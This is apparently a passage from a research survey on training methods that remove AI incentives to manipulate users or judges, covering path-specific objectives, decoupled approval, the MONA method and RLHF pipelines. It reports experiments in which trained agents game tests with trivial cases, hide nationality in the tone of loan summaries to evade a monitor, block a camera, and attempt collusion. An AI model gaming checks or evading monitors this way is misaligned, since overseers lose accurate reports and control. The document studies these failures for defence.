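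People can disagree about whether the clumsy agent behaves well. Farquhar and colleagues say that designers often want an agent to adapt to an accident. But the objective also gives the agent no reason to barge by mistake less often, and if the agent could pull the person out of the river, the objective would give it no reason to do so.

### Why experiments usually can't measure the effect

In the barging example, the designer knows all the rules and can calculate what would have happened. With a real user, the designer would like to learn this from trials, but that is usually impossible, no matter how many trials they run.

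In the AZT example, a researcher might want to know the drug's effect on survival if antibiotic use stayed what it would have been without the drug. Pneumonia affects survival directly, and it also leads doctors to give antibiotics. The researcher therefore needs to know a patient's pneumonia status with AZT for the direct route and without AZT for the route through antibiotics, but no patient can be observed under both conditions.

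Avin and colleagues call pneumonia a *recanting witness*, because it tells one story along one route and a different story along another. A variable $R$ is a recanting witness for the effect of $X$ on $Y$ if the graph contains all of these:

- a path from $X$ to $R$ made only of kept arrows;
- a path from $R$ to $Y$ made only of kept arrows;
- another path from $R$ to $Y$ that includes a cut arrow.

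If a recanting witness exists, no set of experiments determines the path-specific effect. If none exists, and the variables have no hidden common causes, experiments do determine it. (Farquhar and colleagues restate this criterion with a stray "no" that reverses its meaning.)

The proof uses two imaginary populations that no experiment can distinguish. In the first, a third of people respond only if exposed to something, and two thirds respond only if not exposed. In the second, a third always respond, a third respond only if not exposed, and a third never respond. In a trial of either population, one third of people would respond with exposure and two thirds without it. But exposure changes everyone's response in the first population and only a third of people's responses in the second. A path-specific effect with a recanting witness depends on how each person would respond in both conditions,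 so it can differ between the two populations.

An assistant's conversation contains a recanting witness as soon as it lasts more than one step. The assistant's first reply changes the text of the conversation. That text affects how useful the rest of the conversation is, which should count, and the user's later mood, which should not. The objective therefore needs the actual text for the effect on usefulness, and the text as it would have been after the default reply for the effect on mood. Single-step effects avoid this problem because the cut arrows all start at the action, which the researcher can set directly.

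*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the same rule as a requirement that each arrow leaving the treatment carry a single treatment value. Statisticians have not found a way to avoid this restriction. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers four routes from an exposure to an outcome and finds that the effects of the two that share a witness generally can't be identified without stronger assumptions. Avin and colleagues mention one sufficient assumption, that all the effects are linear.

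In a simulator, a designer can avoid this difficulty by running the same simulated person twice. For real people, the designer needs a model of how they respond. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) points to work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who infer users' hidden opinions from gradual shifts in their behavior, then use them to infer what the users would have clicked on if their opinions had been different. This method also relies on assumptions about how opinions change.

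Farquhar and colleagues argue that errors in estimating the natural course do less harm than one might expect. The agent's action does not affect the estimate, so even a wrong estimate gives the agent no incentive to control the delicate state. The agent may just optimize a somewhat inaccurate objective. Armstrong and Gorman's objection, below, shows that this argument applies less widely than it seems to.

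### A recommender with and without the incentive

Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated recommender that David Krueger and colleagues built for an earlier study. Small neural networks recommend ten types of article to ten types of user. Users who click on what they see become more loyal and visit more often. By assumption, all users also become slightly more interested in any type of article they see. Each network learns by gradient descent, and every ten steps the program replaces the worst networks with copies of the best.

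A network does well in this competition if its users have become predictable, so the copying favors networks that change their users. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, on the view that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They then changed the score that decides which networks get copied. In place of the users' current preferences, they used one of three estimates:

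- for the fixed state, the preferences users started with;
- for the policy baseline, the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations;
- for the state baseline, preferences in which each user's favorite type becomes slightly more of a favorite at every step.

Averaged over 100 runs, all three versions reduced preference drift compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline reduced it slightly more than the others. The networks predicted clicks about as accurately as before. Loyalty changed as much as it had without the intervention, as the designers intended. Training took less than 15% longer.

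Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which keeps moving the networks to different groups of users, at first reduced the drift in users' preferences because it slowed learning. Later it made the networks more accurate than the others, and preferences drifted more.

None of the methods stopped the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, because users in this simulation grow fonder of anything they see. An accurate recommender causes more, even with no incentive to change anyone, because it repeatedly shows people their favorite topics. The researchers acknowledge that this environment is not stable in the method's sense. They also couldn't say how much drift would have been right, as they could for barging, because they don't know what desirable behavior toward people's preferences would be.

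The simulation is limited evidence about real recommenders, because the researchers chose how strongly articles change preferences and could compute the alternative histories exactly. It does show that removing a recommender's incentive to influence preferences can leave much of that influence in place.

### Influence without an incentive

Suppose the posts that most interest a person, given their present views, are also the posts most likely to radicalize them. A recommender with a path-specific objective picks those posts only because they interest the person, but the person is radicalized anyway. Farquhar and colleagues give this example and regard such side effects as an important problem for future work.

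Carey's thesis defines an *impact incentive*. An agent has one over a variable if every optimal policy changes that variable from what it would be under some baseline policy, whether or not the agent gains from the change. In a diagram, an impact incentive is possible whenever the decision can affect both the variable and the utility, even if no path runs through the variable to the utility. Any useful assistant meets this condition for its user's mood. So the graphical test that rules out a *control* incentive can't rule out systematic influence.

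Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than side effects. Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players to get them to spend money. One trick is to match a newcomer against a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon. The newcomer loses, attributes the loss to the weapon and buys it. To stop this, the designers have the system predict purchases as if the newcomer's opinion of the weapons had not changed.

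In the first case, the system chooses between an opponent with a plain longsword and one with a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. The newcomer's original opinion rates the two swords equally, so the system predicts that the newcomer will buy the cheaper one whichever opponent they meet. The method works here because the system gains nothing by picking the opponent with the flashy sword.

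If the flashy weapon is a mace instead of a sword, a newcomer who loses to it gains both a higher opinion of maces and some knowledge of how to fight with one, because people use maces differently from swords. The system has to predict what a player with the new knowledge but the old opinion would buy, and its data contain no such player. The knowledge, the opinion and the purchase always occur together. A model that attributes the purchase to the opinion predicts that this player would buy a longsword, but a model that attributes it to the knowledge fits the data equally well and predicts a mace. With the second model, the system pushes the mace as if nobody had intervened.

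A larger dataset might contain a few players with the rare combination, but they may be odd in other ways. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never noticed which weapon was stronger and bought the mace for its looks. The system would then base its treatment of everybody on the artist.

This is a practical case of the identification problem, and it weakens the claim that an inaccurate estimate still removes the incentive. The system's model has no path through the player's opinion, but knowledge is such a close proxy for opinion that the system behaves just as a manipulative one would. The same could happen to an assistant if its designers hold "mood" fixed in the score but let "the user's engagement with the conversation" vary.

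In the comments under the post, researchers who had developed the incentive concept agreed that the lack of a control incentive doesn't make a variable safe from influence. They said they had renamed it the *instrumental* control incentive to make this clearer, and that it describes whether controlling the variable can be a subgoal. Armstrong answered that this understates the danger, because an agent can learn to act as if it were specifically manipulating the variable.

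Another participant gave an example in which the method still helps. A site suggests up to five posts, one after another, and the reader leaves at the first one they don't click. Readers click on a cat post 50% of the time and on their first panda post 40% of the time, but after reading one panda post they click on every later one. An all-cat sequence therefore earns about 0.97 clicks on average and an all-panda sequence earns $0.4\times5=2$, so a click maximizer shows pandas. If the site ignores the change in taste, the panda sequence appears to be worth only about 0.66 clicks, and the site shows cats. The method stops the system from giving up clicks now to change the reader's taste and collect more clicks later. It can't help if every available post changes people's opinions.

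Defending a path-specific objective therefore requires establishing stability case by case. One bad example is enough to show instability. Showing stability is much harder, because anything manipulable must by definition change under *some* behavior, and one has to show that ordinary behavior doesn't come close to it. Farquhar and colleagues call stability contingent, empirical and a matter of degree. Two years later, Carey still considered it an open question for all the examples in this literature.

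A designer who worries about side effects could instead penalize the agent for any distance between the delicate state and its baseline. Carey points out that this restores the control incentive, since the agent now gains by keeping the user's opinions fixed. If a user became interested in astronomy through a friend, the agent would have a reason to steer them away from it. Such a penalty makes sense when designers know where the state should be and want the agent to defend it, for example against other people's extremist content. A path-specific objective is better when people should be free to change but the agent shouldn't try to change them.

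Carey credits Paul Christiano with a further caution, that whether an agent has a control incentive depends on how we draw its diagram. A Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest estimated return. If we draw its utility as the reward, it has a control incentive over the future states that lead to reward. If we draw its utility as its own *estimate* of the return, those states become side effects and the incentive disappears, though the program and its behavior are the same. A path-specific objective does more than redraw a diagram, because it changes the scores that train the agent, but the claim that it leaves no incentive is still always relative to a particular diagram.

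### Earlier proposals as choices of baseline

Farquhar and colleagues show that several older safety proposals can be read as path-specific objectives that differ in what they treat as delicate and what course they assume it takes. Two of these are Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), which formalizes an idea of Chris Olah's, and Krueger and colleagues' remedy.

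| Proposal | Delicate state | What stands in for its real course |
|---|---|---|
| Current-RF optimization | The reward function | Its present settings |
| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | The recorded original preferences |
| Counterfactual reward function | The reward function | What it would be under a safe policy |
| Decoupled approval | The process that produces the score | Its state after a separate draw from the agent's own policy |
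| Moving recommenders between groups of users | The users' preferences | Groups that other recommenders have shaped |
| Taylor's objective | Any chosen channel | What the agent's own policy leads to |

Decoupled approval fits the formula closely, with the query as the candidate action $a$ and the taken action as the default $\bar a$. The judge's score for the query passes through a scoring process whose state depends on the taken action. This score is the quantity $\mathcal U_{\mathbf Z_{\bar a},a}$ for a single step. Decoupled approval needs no simulator because it covers only one step, so there is no recanting witness, and because a judge can score an action that nobody takes.

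Farquhar and colleagues require that the baseline not depend on the agent's current policy, but they classify decoupled approval as a policy baseline with $\bar\pi=\pi$, where the taken action comes from the current policy. Drawing that action separately keeps each query from affecting its own score, but the baseline still shifts as the agent learns, so the standard convergence proofs don't carry over and decoupled approval needs its own. The confounding that caused errors in the uncorrected Q-learning version came from the baseline's dependence on the current policy.

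A baseline outside the agent's control would also help with self-aggrandizing actions. In the earlier example, a corrupting action earned 10 extra points whenever the agent both took it and asked about it, so training favored corruption once the agent chose it more than 10% of the time. If a trusted policy supplied the taken actions instead, and chose the corrupting one 5% of the time, a corrupting query would average 0.5 points throughout training, below the honest query's 1. The drawback is that the learner would never act during training, so it would learn only about situations that the trusted policy reaches.

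Taylor's objective has the same self-reference as decoupled approval. Let $B$ be the channel to ignore, $C$ the outcome and $U$ the utility. For two probability distributions over actions, $d$ and $d'$, define

$$v_d(d')=\mathbb E\left[U(C)\right],\qquad A\sim d,\quad A'\sim d',\quad B\sim P(B\mid do(A)),\quad C\sim P(C\mid do(A'),do(B))$$

The channel responds to $A$, and everything else responds to $A'$. A distribution $d$ is optimal if no $d'$ makes $v_d(d')$ higher than $v_d(d)$, so the agent's behavior must be a best response to the channel that the same behavior would produce. Such a distribution always exists, but it may be a random mixture, and it may do badly in reality. In a commenter's example, an agent outputs 0 or 1, and an opponent sees the output and copies it. The agent scores 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 otherwise. They never differ, so the true score is always 0. Under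 Taylor's objective, the agent should flip a coin, and its calculated score is 0.5 because the calculation assumes the opponent copies a separate flip.

Another comment describes an agent that ignores a warning. A coin toss decides whether someone will press a button. The agent sees the result, then makes either a paperclip, which is valuable if the button is pressed, or a staple, which is valuable if it isn't. We want the agent to base its choice on the coin. Taylor's formula samples the button's state independently of the coin, so the agent always makes whichever product is worth more on average. Farquhar and colleagues' policy baseline avoids this because it predicts the delicate state from the present state, which includes the coin. Their fixed-state baseline would still lead the agent to ignore the coin, because it holds the button in its present state.

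### Influence that builds up over time

No one seems to have trained a language model on a path-specific objective. To do so, the designers would have to decide which facts about a user are delicate, observe them at least in part, and model how they would have changed after a reply the assistant never sent. Farquhar and colleagues list each of these tasks as an obstacle, and all of them are harder when the facts are psychological states such as beliefs.

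*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies simpler restrictions in a theoretical model where an adviser repeatedly helps a person with the same two-way choice. A person who relies on the adviser gives the same answer more approval, so the adviser can gain later by accepting a loss now to cultivate reliance. Capping how much any one message can influence the person doesn't remove this incentive if the cap still leaves some room for cultivation. Resetting the relationship after a small enough number of messages does remove it, because the adviser doesn't have time to benefit from the reliance.

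The model is deliberately minimal, and its result depends on how much the adviser gives up to cultivate reliance. If it gives up nothing, it gains from cultivating reliance however little weight it puts on the future, and shortening the relationship no longer helps. An assistant is in that position when a flattering answer is as easy to write as a frank one and is rated just as well on its merits.

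## Short-sighted optimization with a far-sighted judge

An adviser gains nothing by encouraging reliance if training never credits an action with later scores, as with myopic approval in REALab. *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), by seven researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Sebastian Farquhar, developed this idea into a training method for language models. The model is trained to optimize only one step ahead, but a judge scores each step by considering its effects much further ahead.

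The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an undesired strategy earns a high total reward and at least two of its steps were necessary for that total but not sufficient alone. In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns a high reward. A step ends when a reward arrives or the environment responds, so one reply in a chat is one step. If an assistant gets a five-star rating by complimenting the user, that is a single-step hack. The hack is multi-step if the assistant spends ten messages lowering the user's standards and then gets five stars for poor work.

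The researchers expect multi-step hacks to be harder to catch because early steps can spoil the evaluation of later ones, or lead to situations that no human has seen before. MONA is designed to ensure that training never rewards such strategies, rather than to detect them.

### Two sources of foresight

In state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action

$$a_i=\arg\max_{a}\left(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb E\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]\right)$$

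MONA drops the sum over later steps and adds a forecast:

$$a_i=\arg\max_{a}\left(r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\right)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the judge's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Both agents can learn to take actions that help later in the task. The ordinary agent finds out which early actions lead to later rewards by trying them, because training passes those rewards back to earlier steps. The MONA agent learns that an early action will help later only if the judge predicts it.

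The change to the training code is small. The model completes whole episodes, and the researchers split each one into single steps. They add the approval to each step's reward and apply a standard policy-gradient update.

Suppose an assistant writes two replies. A frank first reply scores 6 and a flattering one scores 5. The second reply scores 6 if the first was frank, but 9 if the first was flattering, because flattery has made the user more generous. Ordinary training favors flattery because it raises the total from 12 to 14, while MONA scores the first reply on its own and favors frankness, 6 to 5. But if the flattery sways the user immediately, so that the flattering reply itself scores 8, MONA also favors flattery.

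### What the incentive theorem concedes

The theorem in *MONA* makes the same point with causal influence diagrams. Action $a_i$ affects $s_i$, the state on which that step's scores depend, and $s_i$ affects every later state. In ordinary training all later rewards are utility nodes, so the diagram contains the path

$$a_i\to s_i\to s_{i+1}\to\cdots\to s_j\to r_j$$

for every later step $j$. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive over every state and reward from step $i$ onward. Under MONA only $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ count as utility, and no path runs from the action through a later state to either of them. The agent has a control incentive over $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, and over nothing that comes later.

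One of those three is the judge's approval. The path $a_i\to s_i\to r_i^A$ stays open, and the researchers concede that the agent still has an incentive to convince a human rater that an action will turn out well. The agent loses only the incentive to prepare the rater for later steps. The proof also requires that the diagram have no arrow from later states back to $r_i^A$, and this condition mattered a great deal in the experiments.

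Removing the incentive for multi-step hacks doesn't guarantee good behavior. Each step toward such a hack might look best to the judge, so the model could stumble on it. The researchers argue that this is much less dangerous than searching for a hack, since long hacks that look good throughout are hard to find by accident. A model might also have acquired its own goals and choose an action that commits its later self to them, even though training doesn't reward this. A shorter horizon doesn't always mean less reward, either. In a small decision problem the researchers constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns the maximum of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

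### Weak tests, slanted summaries and a blocked camera

The researchers built three environments in which they expected ordinary training to produce multi-step hacks. Two of them use the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and have two steps each. In these two, both methods received the same feedback, but only ordinary training passed the second step's reward back to the first.

In the first environment, the model reads a programming problem, writes ten test cases, and then writes code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The code's score is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

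After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and the code returned its input unchanged. Later its code returned a constant. Its observed reward was high, but it did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent earned less observed reward but did better on those tests. Its code for the sorting problem did sort the list. The pattern held across ten training runs per method.

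The MONA agent also tried trivial tests during training, but they earned no extra reward. Varied tests earned none either, because the score ignored coverage. The agent presumably kept writing varied tests because the model already tended to before training, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

The second environment concerns loans. The model summarizes an application, then accepts or rejects it after seeing only the summary. A monitor reads the summary and penalizes any reference to the applicant's nationality. The applications are synthetic. An applicant's cash flow predicts the correct answer 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it every time: accept the Welsh, reject the English. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most

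$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

The MONA agent scored about that much. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly, which it could do only by using nationality, yet its monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's didn't. The ordinary agent had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. For an applicant who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, the summary presented her finances as sound when the application described her as Welsh, but warned that she had almost no money to spare when it described her as English.

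The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce coded summaries, but it doesn't show that pressure from a monitor taught the model to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the model received *more* reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and slanted the tone. The researchers suspect that the model already avoided the subject before this training began, which made tone the easier way to carry the information.

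The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can instead block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. For approval, the researchers took a policy that does the task as intended and used its expected future return from each situation, sometimes with random noise added.

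This set-up let them vary how far ahead the agent optimizes. The agent pushed in a single box when its horizon was one step, but learned to block the camera when its horizon was longer. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though even with a lot of noise some horizon gave good performance without hacking. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more steps, the agent could safely look further ahead. A designer won't usually know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so the researchers advise a cautious guess.

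They repeated the comparison with neural networks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports the final rates from the data they released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and hacked in 91.5% of episodes, while the MONA agent never did and completed the task as intended in 99.9%. MONA also retrained an agent that started out hacking every time, so that it pushed in one box. That rules out the explanation that MONA agents behave well only because they never come across the hack. But the approval in this environment came from a policy that already encoded the right behavior, so the gridworld tests short-sighted training with a nearly ideal judge.

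A fourth environment gave no clear result. Pairs of agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The ordinarily trained agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding their price limits in their opening bids, but always went back to competing, as MONA agents did.

### When approval depends on what happens

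The judge in these experiments scored each step without seeing where it led. In the loan environment, the researchers also tried an alternative that seemed sensible. They gave the agent's summary to a frozen model, which decided the loan, and used the outcome as approval for the summary. The agent was still short-sighted, since it optimized one score for one step. The frozen model never learned, so the two couldn't develop a code together.

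The agent slanted its summaries anyway. Without any training, the frozen model accepted applicants whose summaries sounded positive and rejected the others, so its decisions indirectly depended on nationality. When the researchers changed the nationality on an application, the decisions changed, showing that the hack had returned.

The theorem doesn't cover this scheme because its diagram has an extra path:

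$$\text{summary}\to\text{frozen model's decision}\to\text{outcome}\to\text{approval}$$

The agent can therefore gain by influencing the frozen model. Another measurement helps explain why it learned so quickly. The researchers took the ordinary agent's summaries from different points in training and compared the decisions that the agent and a frozen model made from them. Early in training, the frozen model did almost as well as the agent. Later the agent did much better, so its two steps had by then adapted to each other. Ordinary training had first found a slant that works on any reader, and only later a refinement that works only when the agent reads its own summaries. Freezing the model that reads the summaries blocks the refinement but leaves the original slant fully effective.

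The researchers conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan *seems* good to the judge, and not on its actual consequences. They rank the ways of producing approval from safest to least safe:

| Where the approval comes from | Effect on safety |
|---|---|
| The judge predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Among the safest, but gives no credit for steps the judge couldn't build on |
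| The judge predicts how useful the action will be to an agent that carries on | Still quite safe, and the kind used in the main experiments |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | The forecaster may foresee that a hack will pay without mentioning that it is a hack |
| The judge finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and the result counts | The agent can nudge the judge into completing a hack, as it did with the frozen model |
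| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Close to ordinary training, except for hacks the simulator can't reproduce |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | The same as ordinary training |

*MONA* describes the frozen-model scheme as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The theorem of Uesato and colleagues concerns corruption of the judge's opinion on its way to the learner. They also assume that the opinion is worth following. The loan result is a case where that assumption fails, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. Suppose the query is a slanted summary, and the judge scores it by letting a frozen model decide the loan. The summary earns a high score even if the agent never submits it, because the score reflects what *would* follow from it. Separating the query from the taken action can't help, since nothing corrupted the score.

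The simulated judge in REALab avoided this problem because it was trained on secure rewards that measured the intended task. In the loan environment, the reward for a correct decision itself favored discrimination.

This also complicates a recommendation by Uesato and colleagues that approval should reflect what will happen if this particular agent carries on. The scheme belongs in the second row of the table if the judge predicts what will happen, but in the fifth if the judge runs the agent forward and checks the result.

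### Ngo's case against myopic training

The researcher Richard Ngo raised some of these difficulties in a 2020 essay, which *MONA* acknowledges as the main source of its concern about models that plan on their own account. Ngo doubted that myopic training improves safety enough to justify its drawbacks.

Part of the argument is mathematical. Take any approval function $M(s,a)$ and define an ordinary reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

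$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

Adding the discounted value of the best next action, $\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$, gives back $M(s,a)$. So $M$ is the long-run value that a far-sighted agent would assign to each action under $R$, and short-sighted and far-sighted training have the same best policy. If approval accurately forecasts long-run success, an agent does well by working out the long-run consequences itself, so short-sighted training may still produce an agent that thinks ahead.

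The equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence the scores, but the reason for using MONA is that it might. Ngo argues that a competent judge will be open to influence anyway. For example, an AI might write a novel one paragraph at a time, with a judge scoring each paragraph, and plan a bestseller that contains propaganda for AI. The judge has to predict the rest of the book to know how good the opening paragraph is, and a good enough prediction includes the propaganda, which sways the judge into rewarding the opening. If the judge can't predict the book in that much detail, the propaganda does no harm, but the judge also can't reward any plan that depends on such details. This is a problem for tasks like designing a rocket, where the AI needs credit for choosing the right bolts months before anyone uses them.

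The frozen-model experiment supports half of this dilemma, since a judge who played the future out in detail was exploitable. The other half applies to MONA, whose judge forecasts only roughly and so leaves some good plans unrewarded. How much this hurts performance depends on the task. A crude judge was enough in the two language-model environments, but those tasks had only two steps, and the second was scored directly.

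Defenders of myopic training also have a reply that doesn't depend on the agent's thinking. An agent trained on ordinary reward searches for whatever earns the most over time, so a small mistake in the reward function can make a disastrous plan optimal. With approval, a small mistake usually makes one bad action look slightly better. A human who sees an agent seizing resources to collect more berries can disapprove of the first step. Ngo answered that a human who notices such behavior could penalize it in an ordinary reward too. Who is right then depends on whether people are better at judging actions than outcomes. None of the MONA experiments tested this, because no human did any of the scoring.

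### The price in performance

MONA will nearly always earn less observed reward than ordinary training because it doesn't optimize for the total. It can still outperform its judge. If approval equals the return an expert would get by taking over after the action, MONA picks the action with the highest such return at every step. The researchers prove that it then earns at least as much observed reward as the expert. That proof uses the fourth kind of approval in the table, and because it covers only observed reward, it offers no protection when that reward is wrong.

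MONA gives up brilliant moves that nobody would have approved. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played the now-famous "Move 37", which top players at first took for a blunder. A judge with their understanding would have scored it badly. Giving up such moves in Go would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward may be flawed, a move that nobody understands may be a discovery or a hack, and the researchers would rather lose the discoveries than allow the hacks.

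*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, a critique of the same idea that predates the DeepMind paper, expects the loss to be very large for AI capable enough to make safety pressing. The only follow-up experiments that a search turned up are too small to settle this. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Nathan Heath replaced the ideal judge with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behavior and the other predicting hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations ran only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety.

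Single-step hacks remain as well. In the programming environment, some agents wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer, and the length penalty then discouraged this. Sycophancy within one reply is another example, and the researchers say MONA can't solve it. They recommend making each step no larger than a judge can evaluate accurately, and combining MONA with methods that help judges see more.

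The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought were too weak, and used for too little of importance, to justify its drawbacks. Better monitoring seemed enough to them, and one remarked that there was little serious reward hacking at the time. That premise is weaker now, because the Gemini 4 Argon report and the tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues both describe models taking unintended shortcuts, though neither shows how many of these needed more than one step. The researchers did see a reason to use MONA early when developers can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They imagine an agent that is trained to make money and discovers ransomware. Ordinary training against a scanner may teach the agent to compress the malicious code, much as the REALab agent learned to evade its detector. A MONA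 agent would gain nothing by compressing the code unless the judge thought compression was useful.

Unlike MONA, much current training of agents gives every step credit for the final result, as when a model takes many steps and a program checks only the final answer. *Process supervision*, in which a judge also scores the intermediate steps, doesn't change this if training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The ordinary agents in the loan and programming environments hacked despite such scores. Chat training that scores one response at a time is closer to MONA.

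One of the researchers suggested a slightly looser rule for agents that operate a computer, in which the judge sees the screen that immediately follows each action. If an agent booking a restaurant table clicks on the menu by mistake and the judge approves, the judge can still approve going back at the next step. The agent would waste some clicks but could finish the booking. No published test has compared such an agent with one trained on whether the table was booked.

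## Which of the conditions chat training met

Ordinary chat training has much in common with the formal proposals, although its developers seem to have designed it that way for practical reasons. It usually scores one reply at a time, and the person judging the reply often took no part in the conversation. How closely it matches the proposals depends on who wrote the prompts, who rated the responses, what the raters saw, and when the scoring could change.

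### The pipeline in practice

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early family of instruction-following models. Later training followed the same three-stage procedure, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents those stages as standard.

Customers wrote most of the prompts while trying an earlier version of the model on OpenAI's website, where the company repeatedly notified them that it might train on what they typed. Hired labelers wrote others, mainly to train the first models. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of text, such as a story, and only 8.4% were chat.

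About 40 contractors supplied the ratings. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. The contractors had to infer what the customer wanted, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear. They had taken no part in the customer's session, so this arrangement counts as rater separation.

OpenAI trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. During reinforcement learning, each episode consisted of one random customer prompt and one response, and only the reward model scored the response. The cycle could repeat with new rankings of the latest model's responses, but most of the rankings were of responses from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

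Later pipelines kept this order. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes training with a reward model for text and image prompts and a program that checked answers to math questions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker Nvidia collected ratings for more than 40,000 samples, with prompts taken from public logs of other people's chats with AI systems. More than 6,400 annotators took part, and three to five independently judged each sample. They saw the conversation so far and two candidates for the assistant's last reply, and rated only those candidates. They could search the web but not consult a language model.

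To keep ChatGPT's text out of the dataset, the Nvidia team replaced the assistant's earlier turns with text from other models, which also made the separation stricter. The annotators therefore read user messages that had been written in reply to a different assistant. If the original assistant's replies had led a user to write warmly, the replies the annotators saw had not caused that warmth.

Some developers collect no new ratings. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, takes its scores from a reward model that was already public. According to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF avoid collecting human data in similar ways, because it can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

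At other laboratories, the raters took part in the conversations they judged. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, the same hired workers wrote the messages, chose the better of two replies and continued the conversation from there. The annotators for *Llama 2* (2023), a report on Meta's chat model, also wrote the prompts whose responses they judged.

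Laboratories that kept collecting ratings did so in rounds. About once a week for five weeks, Anthropic updated the models its workers talked to. Meta gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and collected ratings of the latest model's responses before each new round of tuning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports new ratings in every round for Meta's next generation of models.

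### One round as a diagram

A small causal influence diagram can represent the reinforcement learning stage. The response is the decision node, with an information link from the prompt, and the score is the utility node. Arrows run into the score from the prompt, the response and the reward model's settings. Those settings depend on ratings that people gave earlier.

In the diagram, the response has only one outgoing arrow, to the score. No arrow leads to the reward model's settings, because they are fixed during this stage, or to the next prompt, because it comes from a dataset. Nobody reads the response during training, so the diagram contains no user and there can be no control incentive over any person's mood, opinions or standards.

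The language model can still exploit mistakes in the reward model. Anthropic's researchers showed this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and used the other as a check. At first the two reward models gave it similar scores, but eventually the one used in training scored it higher. This is gaming rather than tampering, because the language model never altered the reward model.

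Collecting the ratings needs a separate diagram, because a person does read the response at that stage:

response → rater's impression → rating → reward model's settings

The rating does not directly reward the model that wrote the response. But the reward model will give similar scores to similar responses, so if a response wins by misleading the rater, the next language model learns to write others like it.

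### Seven conditions

The formal proposals suggest six conditions that would help keep a model from gaining by influencing its judge. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) adds a seventh, about how developers choose between models. The verdicts below apply to pipelines like InstructGPT's, with exceptions where other laboratories did something different.

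| Condition | Where it comes from | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater had no prior contact with the model in that conversation | Path-specific objectives, which give the judge's state the value it would have had without the agent's influence | Met | Contractors judged strangers' prompts. Not met where the same workers chatted and rated |
| The rater scored the response before it could act on them | Decoupled approval | Partly met | The response had no other effects first, but the rater had to read it |
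| No response earned credit for later ratings | Myopic optimization, as in *MONA* | Met | Each episode ended after one response |
| The reward function stayed fixed during optimization | Current-RF optimization and frozen preference models | Met within a round | Developers often retrained the reward model between rounds |
| Corruption was equal across the compared responses | Decoupled approval | Partly met | A rater's general mood cancels out, but the persuasiveness of one response does not |
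| Approval was accurate | Decoupled approval and *MONA* | Not met | Raters and reward models made systematic mistakes and rarely knew the consequences |
| No outer loop selected models on users' reactions | Krueger and colleagues | Partly met | The documented comparisons used hired raters or reward models, but the training method does not rule out selection on users' reactions |

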